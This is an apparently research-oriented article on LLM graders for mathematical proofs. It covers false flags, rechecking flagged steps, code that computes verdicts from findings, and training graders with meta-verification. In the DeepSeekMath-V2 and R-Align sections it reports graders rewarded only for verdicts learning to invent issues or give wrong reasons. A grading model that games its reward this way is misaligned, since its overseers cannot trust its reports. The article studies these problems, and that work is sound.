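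That wording alone can't be used to detect a false acceptance. Mittal and Arike compared false acceptances with correct rejections, and a judge will naturally sound more approving when it approves. Comparing false acceptances with correct acceptances would show whether o4-mini sounds any different when its approval is deserved.

More usefully, they found that the bad steps o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 against 0.139). The missed steps more often contained procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". An unflagged step written mostly in words therefore deserves more suspicion than one full of formulas.

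### False flags

Mittal and Arike also showed their judges whole solutions and asked for the first step that didn't follow, if there was one. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions. But o4-mini also reported one in 40.4% of the unaltered originals, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 49.3% and GPT-4.1 in 54.9%. People had approved every step of those originals, so nearly all of these reports should be false.

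Asking for stricter grading catches more errors but also produces more false flags. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-8B check the olympiad solutions from Pandit and colleagues, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to be more critical. With the more critical prompt, it located the first error in 18.0% of flawed solutions, up from 12.8%, but passed 78.6% of sound solutions, down from 94.0%.

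Zhou and colleagues also made Qwen3-8B stricter or more lenient without changing the prompt. The model tends to write one paragraph per step, separated by blank lines. They recorded its activations at the blank line before paragraphs that rightly rejected a wrong step, and before paragraphs that wrongly accepted the same step in another run. They then added the average difference to the model's activations while it graded new solutions. At the best setting, this cut under-critical mistakes by a third. A similar adjustment towards leniency cut over-critical mistakes by 56.5%. When applied to every solution, each adjustment reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

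Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model already leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph about it. If so, a fluent explanation of why a step is wrong is weaker evidence of an error than it seems.

### What a flag is worth

Even a low rate of false flags adds up over a long solution. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that a sound 20-step solution gets at least one flag is

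1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Now suppose the grader marks 100 such solutions, of which 70 are sound, and flags 80% of the unsound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| Unsound | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

Only 24 of the 47 flagged solutions are unsound, so a flag alone is wrong about half the time. The share that are unsound depends heavily on how often the grader flags correct steps. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of them, about 78% of flagged solutions are unsound, but at 5%, only about 35% are.

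Measured rates give a similar range. With the same mix of 70 sound and 30 unsound solutions, o4-mini's rates in the test by Mittal and Arike would produce about 28 flagged solutions of each kind, so a flagged solution would be about as likely to be sound as unsound. GPT-5's rates in the test by Pandit and colleagues would flag about 10 sound and 28 unsound solutions, making roughly three in four flagged solutions unsound. In that benchmark itself, 96% of flagged solutions were unsound, mainly because 158 of the 200 solutions were flawed.

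Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.6% of correct steps, and the solutions averaged 9.3 steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would have flagged about 42% of sound solutions of that length, but it flagged only 14%. Many of its false flags may have been on correct steps in flawed solutions, where they don't change the verdict. Sound solutions may also have been shorter than average.

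These figures cover all flagged solutions, but a verdict is inconsistent only if the grader also passes the solution. That pass is informative if the grader overrules true and false flags at different rates. Starting from the even odds in the table, if it overrules false flags three times as often as true ones, about three in four inconsistent passes are deserved. If it overrules both equally often, the odds stay even. A developer can estimate the actual odds by having experts settle a random sample of the logged mismatches. Without such an estimate, automatically favouring either half is a guess.

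### Settling a single case

A developer can settle a single case by having a model recheck only the flagged step with the final answer hidden, by running a calculation, or by asking a person. No published study seems to have tested any of these methods on solutions that a grader passed despite marking a step wrong, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

Sun and colleagues found that a right answer can make graders excuse bad steps, so it is sensible to hide the answer when rechecking the steps. Mittal and Arike's first experiment is the nearest test of such a recheck. The judge saw only one step and the steps before it, and had to say whether the step followed from them.

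| Judge | Bad steps caught | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

Suppose the first grader's flag has an even chance of being right, and o4-mini rechecks the step with these error rates. If o4-mini also rejects the step, the chance that the step is wrong rises to about 90% (0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.104)). If it accepts the step, the chance falls to about 8%. These figures assume that the second judge's mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's, so a different model is a better choice than the same one. Even with a different model, the figures are probably optimistic, because a step that misled one grader is likely to be harder than average. Mittal and Arike also didn't run the experiment with the answer visible, so their results don't show how much hiding the answer helps.

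Rechecking only the flagged step may also miss an error in a nearby step. When the judges saw whole solutions and reported an error, they named the exact step only about two-thirds of the time, though they were within two steps 76% to 81% of the time. On average, the step they named was too early, so if the recheck clears a flagged step, it should go on to the next few.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked each step of olympiad solutions in a separate call. The model had to judge whether the step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, although it could also see the later ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the F1 score for finding flawed solutions rose from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions found with the share of rejections that were correct. But their system also computed the verdict from the step labels, so checking steps separately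 may not account for all of the gain.

Some systems limit the information a checker receives. In *Solver Agent* (2026), which does calculations in theoretical physics, the step checker receives only the step and the earlier results that step relies on. It has its own computing tools and can return a counterexample. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses a "blind process verifier" that reads a solver's work without access to the outcome. The step judge in *ChainUQ* doesn't receive the reference answer, but it does receive the solver's conclusion, so its own assessment of that conclusion could still influence its verdicts on the steps.

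A grader also needs time to reason when it rechecks. Pandit and colleagues found that majority voting over up to 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20b did not meaningfully improve its step labels, but letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71.

The simplest way to settle a disputed calculation is to run it. A calculator settles both flags in the pens report. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a system that checks the key claims in a solution this way. For each claim, a language model chooses SymPy for algebra, Z3 for logical constraints, or Python for exact arithmetic and going through cases, then writes the call. The system stops at the first claim that fails. But a calculation can't settle whether an argument is complete, and the model may translate the claim wrongly when it writes the call.

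The tool can also return a wrong result. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) secretly replaced one tool result per problem with a plausible false one while two Claude models worked on 31 fairly easy problems. Without checking, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% and Sonnet 5's from 100% to 81.5%. When a prompt made them reconsider every solution before submitting it, both models got every graded problem right.

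In another version, the solver could send a disputed result to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the problem and the claim. The final answer was right all seven times a solver did this. The method is similar to rechecking a flagged step alone, and to Xu's probe, which asked the judges a question again in a fresh conversation. But seven cases are very few, and the solvers chose when to ask, perhaps mostly when the error was obvious. They were also solving problems rather than grading them.

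Human judgment is the best-tested option, since most of these studies use it as the standard for measuring graders, but it is slow. The mathematicians who labelled the olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues averaged 90 minutes grading each one and 63 minutes reviewing it, with reference solutions and software to help. At that rate, the 47 flagged solutions in the example above would take about 120 hours. Checking a single disputed step should usually take much less time, so it makes sense to mark that step and send people only the mismatches that a calculation or a recheck has not resolved.

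## Does computing the verdict from the findings solve the problem?

Settling disputed steps one at a time is slow, so a developer may prefer to prevent disputes by having the grader report only its findings and using ordinary code to apply the acceptance rule. The verdict then can't contradict the findings. But the code can't check the mathematics, so the verdict will still be wrong if the grader flags a step in a correct solution or misses the error in a flawed one.

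Computing the verdict from the findings is sometimes clearly an improvement. Liu and colleagues' auditor gave a 3 or a 4 to 22 research packages in which it had found a critical fault. The rubric prescribes a 1 for such a fault, and code that tied the score to the finding would have entered it. The code also wouldn't have rounded the mean up to the threshold.

### How CXBench overrules its judge

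*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the LLM judge give a verdict and has code correct it. The benchmark has 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. An AI agent handles a simulated customer's request, and the grader checks separately whether the agent got the right result and whether it followed the required process. Code checks the parts of the process that are a matter of record, such as the order of events. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the parts that need interpretation, such as whether the agent promised an outcome without grounds.

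The judge works through a checklist. Each finding names a requirement and gives a pass or fail, a severity (critical, major or minor), a place in the record and the evidence. The judge also gives an overall verdict, to which the code applies four rules:

1. If any finding is a fail, the verdict is fail.
2. If there is at least one finding and all of them pass, the verdict is pass.
3. If the list of findings is empty, the judge's own verdict stands.
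4. The code records any override with the grade.

The first rule is the every-step rule applied to a checklist. Severity makes no difference, so one "minor" fail is enough.

The second rule can overrule a correct verdict. If the judge fails a run for a problem that isn't on the checklist but marks every listed item as a pass, the code turns that fail into a pass. The same would happen to an incomplete proof in which every step is correct. A mathematics grader that uses this rule therefore needs a separate finding on whether the proof is complete.

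The third rule prevents accidental passes. In logic, and in languages such as Python, "every finding passed" is true of an empty list, so without this rule a judge that returned no findings would pass every run.

The fourth rule let Yu and colleagues count the contradictions. Seven models each attempted all 120 tasks, and the code changed 2 of the judge's 840 verdicts. Both runs had already failed other checks, so no score changed. When GPT-6 Astra judged 720 of the same runs, the code changed no verdicts.

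That is a rate of about 0.2%, and the judge had many chances to contradict itself, since it failed at least 428 of the 840 runs. A mathematics grader may still contradict itself more often, because checklist questions are narrow. This judge's response format also puts the overall verdict before the findings. If the judge wrote them in that order, the verdict may have influenced the findings.

Ordinary mistakes were more common than contradictions. An expert graded 120 runs by one of the agents, GPT-5.4 mini. The judge disagreed with the expert on 14 of them, passing 10 that the expert failed and failing 4 that the expert passed. The two contradictions, where the verdict was overridden, were also on runs by this agent. The judge may well do worse on new material, because Yu and colleagues had used these 120 runs to refine it. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra as the judge also changed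 the process verdict on about 8% of runs, although both produced few contradictions.

The benchmark's headline figure is that 466 of the 840 runs were "false-passes", which Yu and colleagues define as runs where the agent got the right result by an improper process. For example, an agent may file a bank dispute correctly but not tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation. The figure doesn't count contradictory verdicts. In such a case, the grader passed the result, failed the process, and so failed the run. The "false" pass is the one that a grader looking only at results would have given.

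### One wrong step in ten

Other rules can produce a different verdict from the same findings. Suppose a grader labels ten steps and flags only the fourth, so the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the labels | 0, a fail |
| Average the labels | 0.9, a pass at most pass marks |
| Take the weakest label that the conclusion relies on | A fail if it relies on step 4, otherwise a pass |
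| List the errors and pass if the list is empty | One error, a fail |
| Never let step labels override the final verdict | Whatever the final verdict was |

Guo and colleagues apply the every-step rule by multiplying the labels. This catches the error, but it also fails solutions in which the solver later corrected the wrong step or never used it.

An average hides the error, especially in a longer solution, where one wrong step in twenty still gives 0.95. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) gives a medical example in which an AI system correctly names three symptoms of a heart attack, then recommends seeing a therapist when the patient needs to go to hospital immediately. Three of its four statements are right, so the average is 0.75, which passes if the pass mark is 0.7.

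Meshkov's alternative is the power mean, which covers the whole range between the average and the minimum:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls it moves towards the lowest value. For nine 1s and a 0, it gives 0.9 at p = 1, 0.81 at p = 0.5 and 0.35 at p = 0.1. At p = −1 it is practically 0. (Meshkov replaces each 0 with a billionth there, to avoid dividing by zero.)

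The method also has an extra penalty for statements that fail completely. At the middle setting (p = 1), it multiplies the average by the share of statements that didn't fail completely. For the ten steps, that gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is still above a pass mark of 0.8. A stricter setting would fail the solution, but at every setting the score is the same whether or not the conclusion relies on step 4.

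*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does consider which claims rely on which others. Its system checks the work of AI agents on tasks such as programming. It breaks the agent's account into claims and records the links between them, and no intermediate claim can have a better status than the weakest claim it relies on. In the ten-step example, this rule fails the solution if the conclusion relies on step 4, directly or through other steps, and passes it if step 4 belongs to an abandoned attempt. But a language model identifies the links, and a missing link would let the error through.

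The final result is exempt from this rule. The system checks it directly against the task's requirements, because a program can work even if the agent's explanation of it is wrong. That makes sense for a program, which can be run. In a proof, the argument is the result, so the same exemption would let a broken proof pass.

A grader can also list only the errors it finds, with an empty list meaning "correct". This gives the same verdict as the product, and the grader doesn't have to label every sound step. But a grader that stopped early or skipped half the solution can also return an empty list. A label for every step at least shows that the grader wrote something about each one.

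*PRISM*, by contrast, is designed so that step quality can't override the final verdict, and one wrong step in ten doesn't turn a pass into a fail. Under this rule, a solution can pass with a step marked wrong without contradiction.

### Is decomposed grading more accurate?

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) splits the grading by type of flaw instead of by step. In its benchmark, IneqMath, models solve olympiad-level inequality problems. One judge checks the final answer, and four others look for general claims based on a few examples, gaps in the logic, rounded numbers where exact ones are needed, and wrong arithmetic. The arithmetic judge turns the calculations into Python code and runs them. A solution passes only if all five judges pass it.

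The team first tried a single judge that assessed the answer and all four types of flaw at once. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 80 solutions and describe the agreement as poor. The specialised judges did much better on the same set. The answer judge was right every time, three of the others were right 91% to 96% of the time, and the arithmetic judge was right 71% of the time.

Sheng and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score of 0.93, but that is the average over the five judges, not a score for the combined verdict. If the judges' errors were independent, all five would be right on only about 60% of solutions (0.91 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.71). The combined verdict should be right more often than that, because a flawed solution correctly fails if even one judge rejects it. However, a single false alarm also fails a sound solution.

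Guo and colleagues grade each step in a separate call and tell the model which types of error to look for, such as guessing and circular reasoning. To see which change helps, they tried each one alone and then both together, and measured F1 for finding flawed solutions to competition problems.

| Grader | Whole solution | Separate steps | Whole solution, error types named | Separate steps, error types named |
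|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, nearly all the gain came from naming the error types. Also splitting the solution into steps added only 0.6 points, and splitting alone made the grader slightly worse. The other three models gained more from splitting, about 5 to 9 points when it was the only change. All four models are from 2025 or earlier.

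These scores also favour strict graders. Of the 204 problems, 146 have a final answer, and experts found flaws in about 60% of the solutions to those problems. A grader that rejected all of those solutions would get an F1 of about 75, which is higher than several entries in the table. Multiplying the labels makes a grader stricter, so some of the improvement may come from rejecting more solutions, both sound and flawed. F1 alone doesn't show how many sound solutions the method wrongly rejected.

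The method costs more than a single call to the same model but less than using a stronger model. Grading the whole set with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 37 cents in single calls and 97 cents in separate steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached almost the same F1 (83.3) by grading whole solutions, but it cost $9.32.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had their system choose the best of five attempts at command-line tasks. On 36 tasks the attempts included both successes and failures, and the system was credited with a good choice on 30 of them. A baseline that used the same model to score transcripts was credited with 24. But the system could run programs and inspect files, which the baseline couldn't. A choice also counted as good if any of the attempts tied for first had succeeded, and the system's handful of verdict levels probably produces more ties than a fine-grained score.

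Splitting up the grading often helps, but none of these comparisons shows that computing the verdict is the reason, because the graders also answered narrower questions, in separate calls or with better tools. A cleaner test compares the verdict from the same report before and after applying the code. In CXBench, the code made almost no difference. A similar test of a fact-checking system had a worse result.

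### Correct verdicts lost in fact-checking

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built a fact-checker around a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. For each claim, the judge gives a verdict and marks whether each passage of evidence supports or refutes the claim, and with what confidence. It also estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers. Code then applies four rules:

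- **Stance:** a "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** a "supported" verdict needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the claim.
- **Conflict:** if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a reporting expression such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

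If a verdict breaks a rule, the code replaces it with "not enough information". One claim in the test is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge had a passage stating that the holiday honours them. It marked the passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its reasoning, but its verdict was "supported". The code found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

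In the main test, on 293 claims with evidence that was easy to find, the code replaced 24 verdicts.

| Rule | Verdicts replaced | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. The loss was entirely on the 100 claims from AVeriTeC, the dataset of real-world claims that Xu also used, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. On simpler claims based on Wikipedia, the rules did not reduce the number of correct verdicts overall.

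The attribution rule caused most of the errors, some of them because of a bug. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered the rule because "states" can be a reporting verb. Fixing the word list would help, but the stance rule also lost correct verdicts, and that problem is harder to fix. In two cases, two passages supported a claim only when taken together. The judge marked each as partial support, so no single passage satisfied the rule, even though the verdict was right.

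Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten models the same evidence and applied every rule except attribution. The code replaced 114 verdicts, overturning 57 correct ones and correcting 22 wrong ones. The net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to a loss of 15 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Muse Glimmer often called a claim supported while reporting too little coverage, and the coverage rule alone replaced 15 of its verdicts. How much a rule hurts accuracy therefore depends on how reliably the model fills in the fields the rule uses.

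In 27 of the 114 cases, spread across eight of the ten models, the verdict contradicted every passage the judge had assessed with confidence. The passage labels were right in 19 of the 27, so Pavlíček and colleagues argue that the code should have computed the verdict from those labels instead of falling back on "not enough information". In the main test, that would have corrected all five cases like the Labor Day claim.

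That argument is strong for the Qwen models, whose passage labels were right in all 14 of their cases. The other models' labels were right in only 5 of 13, so computing the verdict from the findings would have been a poor policy for them, though 13 cases are too few to be sure. A developer can check whether the policy suits a particular grader by keeping the grader's original verdict, as CXBench does, and having people judge a sample of the cases where the computed verdict overrides it.

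### Limiting the damage from false flags

A stricter rule makes a false flag more likely to get a correct solution rejected. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs its grader eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. This is a good way to catch a subtle error that most runs miss. But if each run wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, the rule would reject about 34% of them if the runs' mistakes were independent, and fewer if the runs shared mistakes.

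One way to soften a strict rule is to let only serious errors fail a solution. For their benchmark of university-level proofs, Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction or extra justification. The experts had to read the whole proof because the first error is often minor and the fatal one comes later. Kong and colleagues also found that models that write better proofs are generally better at rejecting bad ones, but may penalise minor issues too.

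Suppose a solution fails only if the grader finds a fatal error, and the grader labels a quarter of its false flags fatal. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, the share of correct 20-step solutions that fail drops from about a third to about a tenth. But the grader will sometimes label a fatal error recoverable and pass a bad proof.

Code can also enforce rules based on severity labels. A rule that capped the score after a "Major Error" would have stopped Gemini 3 Pro from giving 11 out of 14 points to the trigonometry answer in Mao and colleagues' study. But a lenient grader could label the same mistake minor, and the report would then be consistent and just as wrong. CXBench avoids this problem by ignoring severity, so any fault, however minor, fails the run.

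Sun, Chen and colleagues' system instead fixes the severity before checking the work, by marking each requirement as a "must" or a "should". Breaking a "should" can't refute the result, though it lowers the result's status and can decide between otherwise equal candidates. Breaking a "must" refutes the result only if the evidence is conclusive, and the system saves that evidence so that others can rerun the check. In one case, a program for a matrix calculation had passed the benchmark's own tests. The system tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which the program's output fails the condition stated in the task, a failure that is hard to dismiss as a false alarm.

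Good evidence doesn't help if the grader misinterprets the requirement. On two of the 36 tasks, the system interpreted one clause of the task too literally and therefore rejected the only working attempt.

A mathematics grader usually can't run a proof, but the prompt can require it to name, for every step it flags, the later step or conclusion that no longer follows. A flag that doesn't name one would go to a second check instead of failing the solution. This should remove many flags on matters of style, and on wrong steps that the solver later corrected or never used. A grader that misreads the mathematics could still report a consequence that doesn't exist.

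The verdict depends on how the question is worded. If the grader is asked whether the errors change the final answer, it will dismiss both flags in the pens solution, because correcting the two products leaves the total at 52 pounds. It will keep both flags if asked whether the total follows from correct steps, and the solution then fails.

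## Can a grader be trained so that its findings and its verdict agree?

Code can make a verdict follow from the findings, but it can't improve the findings. Training could improve both, depending on what it rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many outputs, each gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. If a grader is rewarded only for the right overall score, it can invent issues or ignore real ones without losing any reward.

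### A reward that ignores the findings

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified this problem while training a grader for olympiad-style proofs. The grader summarises the issues it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. At first, the reward was

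R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the grader's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the report contains a summary and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

The reward in this formula does not depend on whether the issues exist, so a grader that gives a flawed proof 0 because of an error it made up gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues discuss only flawed proofs, but the same problem arises with sound ones. If a grader lists two false errors in a sound proof and then passes it, the pass is right and the reward is 1, so training reinforces an inconsistent verdict. When the errors are real and the pass is wrong, the score part of the formula already lowers the reward.

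Their remedy was to add meta-verification, in four stages:

1. They trained a first grader with the reward above.
2. Experts rated the quality of its reports as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings.
4. They trained the grader with the reward R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating.

A report gets a rating of 0 if every issue in it is mistaken, and 0.5 if only some are. If all the issues are real, or the report lists none, it gets 0.5 if it contains a misstatement or its score doesn't match its issues, and 1 otherwise.

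The table applies both rewards to the pens solution, which has two wrong products and a correct total, assuming the errors are fatal and the expert's score is 0.

| Grader's report | Score-only reward | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong products, score 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One invented error, score 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No issues, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both wrong products, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
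| Both wrong products, score 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one of the wrong products, score 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that a report that finds nothing wrong with a terrible proof can still get a rating of 1, because the meta-verifier's instructions exclude missed errors. Only the score part of the reward penalises such a report. A mismatch between score and issues lowers the rating to 0.5, the same as a typo.

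On proofs held back from training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. A report whose score doesn't match its issues gets at most 0.5, so the meta-verifier's own ratings imply a rough upper limit of 30% mismatched reports before and 8% after. The true rates are probably well below these limits, because invented issues and misstatements also lower the average.

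But the meta-verifier both rated the reports and supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Having experts rate the new reports would show how much.

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs without experts. The grader writes several reports on a proof, and the meta-verifier checks every report that lists an issue. If enough of the reports with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported issues, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise, it goes to an expert or is left out. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

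### Nemotron's check of scores against defects

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used an almost identical meta-verification prompt when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. One part of the prompt, "score analysis", is for checking whether the grader's final score matches the defects it found. The finished system scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

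The check only helped make training examples, and it doesn't run when the finished system grades a proof. Of the 414,890 texts that one version of the model learned to imitate, 52,016 show a model checking a grading report. Moshkov and colleagues don't report whether these examples made the grader more consistent.

While searching for solutions, the system accepts a proof only if all 16 gradings, eight from each of two versions of the model, give it full marks. On 300 difficult proofs, which a jury of three other models judged right or wrong, this rule accepted about 1% of the wrong ones but rejected 81% of the right ones. One of the 25 accepted proofs relied on an invalid symmetry argument and got 0 from the jury, although all 24 gradings of it, including eight from a third version of the model, had given it full marks. Comparing scores with reported defects can't catch this error, because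 the graders reported no fatal defect.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the reward affects a grader's reasons in *R-Align*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B to compare two responses to a request, explain which is better and give a verdict. They rewarded one copy whenever its verdict was right, and the other only when its reasons were right too. The table gives the share of right verdicts that came with wrong reasons.

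| Benchmark | Before training | Reward for verdict only | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training made the reasons worse on all three benchmarks, even though the verdicts became slightly more accurate. The effect was less clear for the smaller Qwen3-8B, where verdict-only training raised the share on two benchmarks and lowered it on the third, each time by about one or two points. Rewarding both the verdicts and the reasons lowered the share on all three.

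Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether a grader's reasons matched them, so some valid but different reasons may count as wrong. A wrong reason can also still support the verdict. In one example, the grader prefers a comforting reply because it has bullet points, while the reference reason is the reply's empathy. The experiment therefore shows that verdict-only rewards can damage the findings, but not that they produce more inconsistent verdicts.

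The training method in *Judging the Justification* (2026) comes closer to testing consistency. It rewards the grader for giving valid, well-supported reasons for its verdict, whether or not they resemble a reference explanation. It always ranks a right verdict above a wrong one, and ranks judgments with the same outcome by the quality of their arguments.

One advantage of a reference is that it can expose errors the grader missed. Kong and colleagues trained their proof grader with a meta-verifier that compares each report with an expert's annotations of the same proof. They used the same comparison to test other models on 888 proofs. The average share of flawed proofs correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its reasons were also right. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct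 rejections had inadequate reasons.

The disadvantage is that Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 expert annotations to train the grader. They had chosen difficult proofs, most of them flawed, and a grader trained on those alone might have learned to reject nearly everything. To balance the set, they had models repair some of the flawed proofs and added about 1,200 repaired versions that passed a check by stronger models.

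Researchers haven't settled how best to combine the two rewards. Shao and colleagues multiply them, as does *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), so bad reasons lower the reward even when the verdict is right. But *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a model to check images, got better results by keeping the two objectives separate and having the model mark faults with boxes instead of describing them.

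### Choosing which reports to imitate

A grader can also learn by imitating good grading reports, in which case the important choice is which reports to keep. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, had a reasoning model grade solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people have labelled individual steps. They then compared two ways of filtering the reports:

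- The step filter kept a report only if its step labels matched the human ones. This left 65,000 reports.
- The outcome filter looked only at the label on the last step. It kept a report if that label was "correct" and the final answer was right, or "incorrect" and the answer was wrong. This left 128,000.

Small graders, one trained on each set, were used to guide a search for solutions to competition problems. The grader trained on the step-filtered set did clearly better, even though it had about half as many training examples.

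The total in the pens solution is right, so the outcome filter keeps any report that labels step 3 correct, including one that misses both wrong products. The step filter would reject that report because two of its labels are wrong. The outcome filter also discards a report that catches both errors but marks step 3 wrong for relying on them.

This comparison used one small model, but the reason for the result seems likely to apply to larger ones. The result is evidence about the quality of the findings but not about consistency, because neither filter compares the step labels with a separate overall verdict.

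Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once their grader had marked a step incorrect, it became more likely to mark later steps incorrect, which they call "step label interference". If the first flag is false, the grader can go on to flag more correct steps and fail the solution, so its verdict agrees with its findings even though the findings are false.

### Voting on verdicts or on steps

Rahman and colleagues trained graders that do write both step labels and a final verdict. They wanted training reports without relying on human labels or known answers, so they spent more computation on grading. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded them. They then produced training reports in several ways:

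- **Single grading:** use one report on each solution.
- **Verdict voting:** write 16 reports, take the majority verdict, and pick a random report that has it.
- **Step voting:** write 16 reports, take the majority label for each step, and pick a random report whose labels all match.
- **Critique:** write one report, have the same model criticise it, and merge the two into a corrected report.
- **Reference answer:** show the grader the correct answer.

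They trained Qwen2.5-14B on each set of about 63,000 reports, once with written reasons and once with labels alone. The table shows how well each grader found the first wrong step on ProcessBench. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

| Training reports | F1, labels only | F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single grading | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
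| Reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Verdict voting | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Verdict voting, then critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step voting | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Step voting came first in both columns, but it beat verdict voting by less than a point. Among the labels-only graders, verdict voting did better on two of ProcessBench's four sets of problems. The advantage of voting over a single grading is much clearer.

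Rahman and colleagues attribute the lower score with reference answers to anchoring. They say a grader that knows the answer marks flawed steps correct when the solution reaches that answer and sound steps incorrect when it doesn't. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a right answer makes graders excuse bad steps.

But they don't measure anchoring. They labelled 788 steps themselves and found that step voting matched their labels on 89% and single grading on 76%, but they report no figure for grading with a reference answer. In the table, adding reference answers to single grading raised F1 from 63.9 to 66.4. Step voting used 16 reports per solution, while the reference method apparently used one. A fair test of anchoring would give all 16 graders the reference answer and see whether step voting got worse.

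Neither kind of voting removes inconsistent reports. If most of the 16 verdicts are Yes, verdict voting can pick a report with a Yes verdict and two steps marked wrong. Step voting can also pick such a report, because it checks only the step labels. The trained grader then learns to reproduce any contradictions that remain.

Only the critique method addresses the problem. Its prompt includes a warning about an "inconsistent final verdict", and the merging prompt includes an instruction to make the verdict match the corrected analysis. ProcessBench doesn't score the verdict separately, so we can't tell from the results whether this worked. A simpler safeguard would be to check every report before training and discard those whose verdict doesn't match their findings.

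### When the grader supplies the reward

Rahman and colleagues then used their graders to train a model that solves problems. Their simplest reward depends only on the verdict y, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, provided the solution has the right format. A second reward also counts the share of steps marked correct, k out of n:

r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

| Report on the pens solution | Verdict-only reward | Blended reward |
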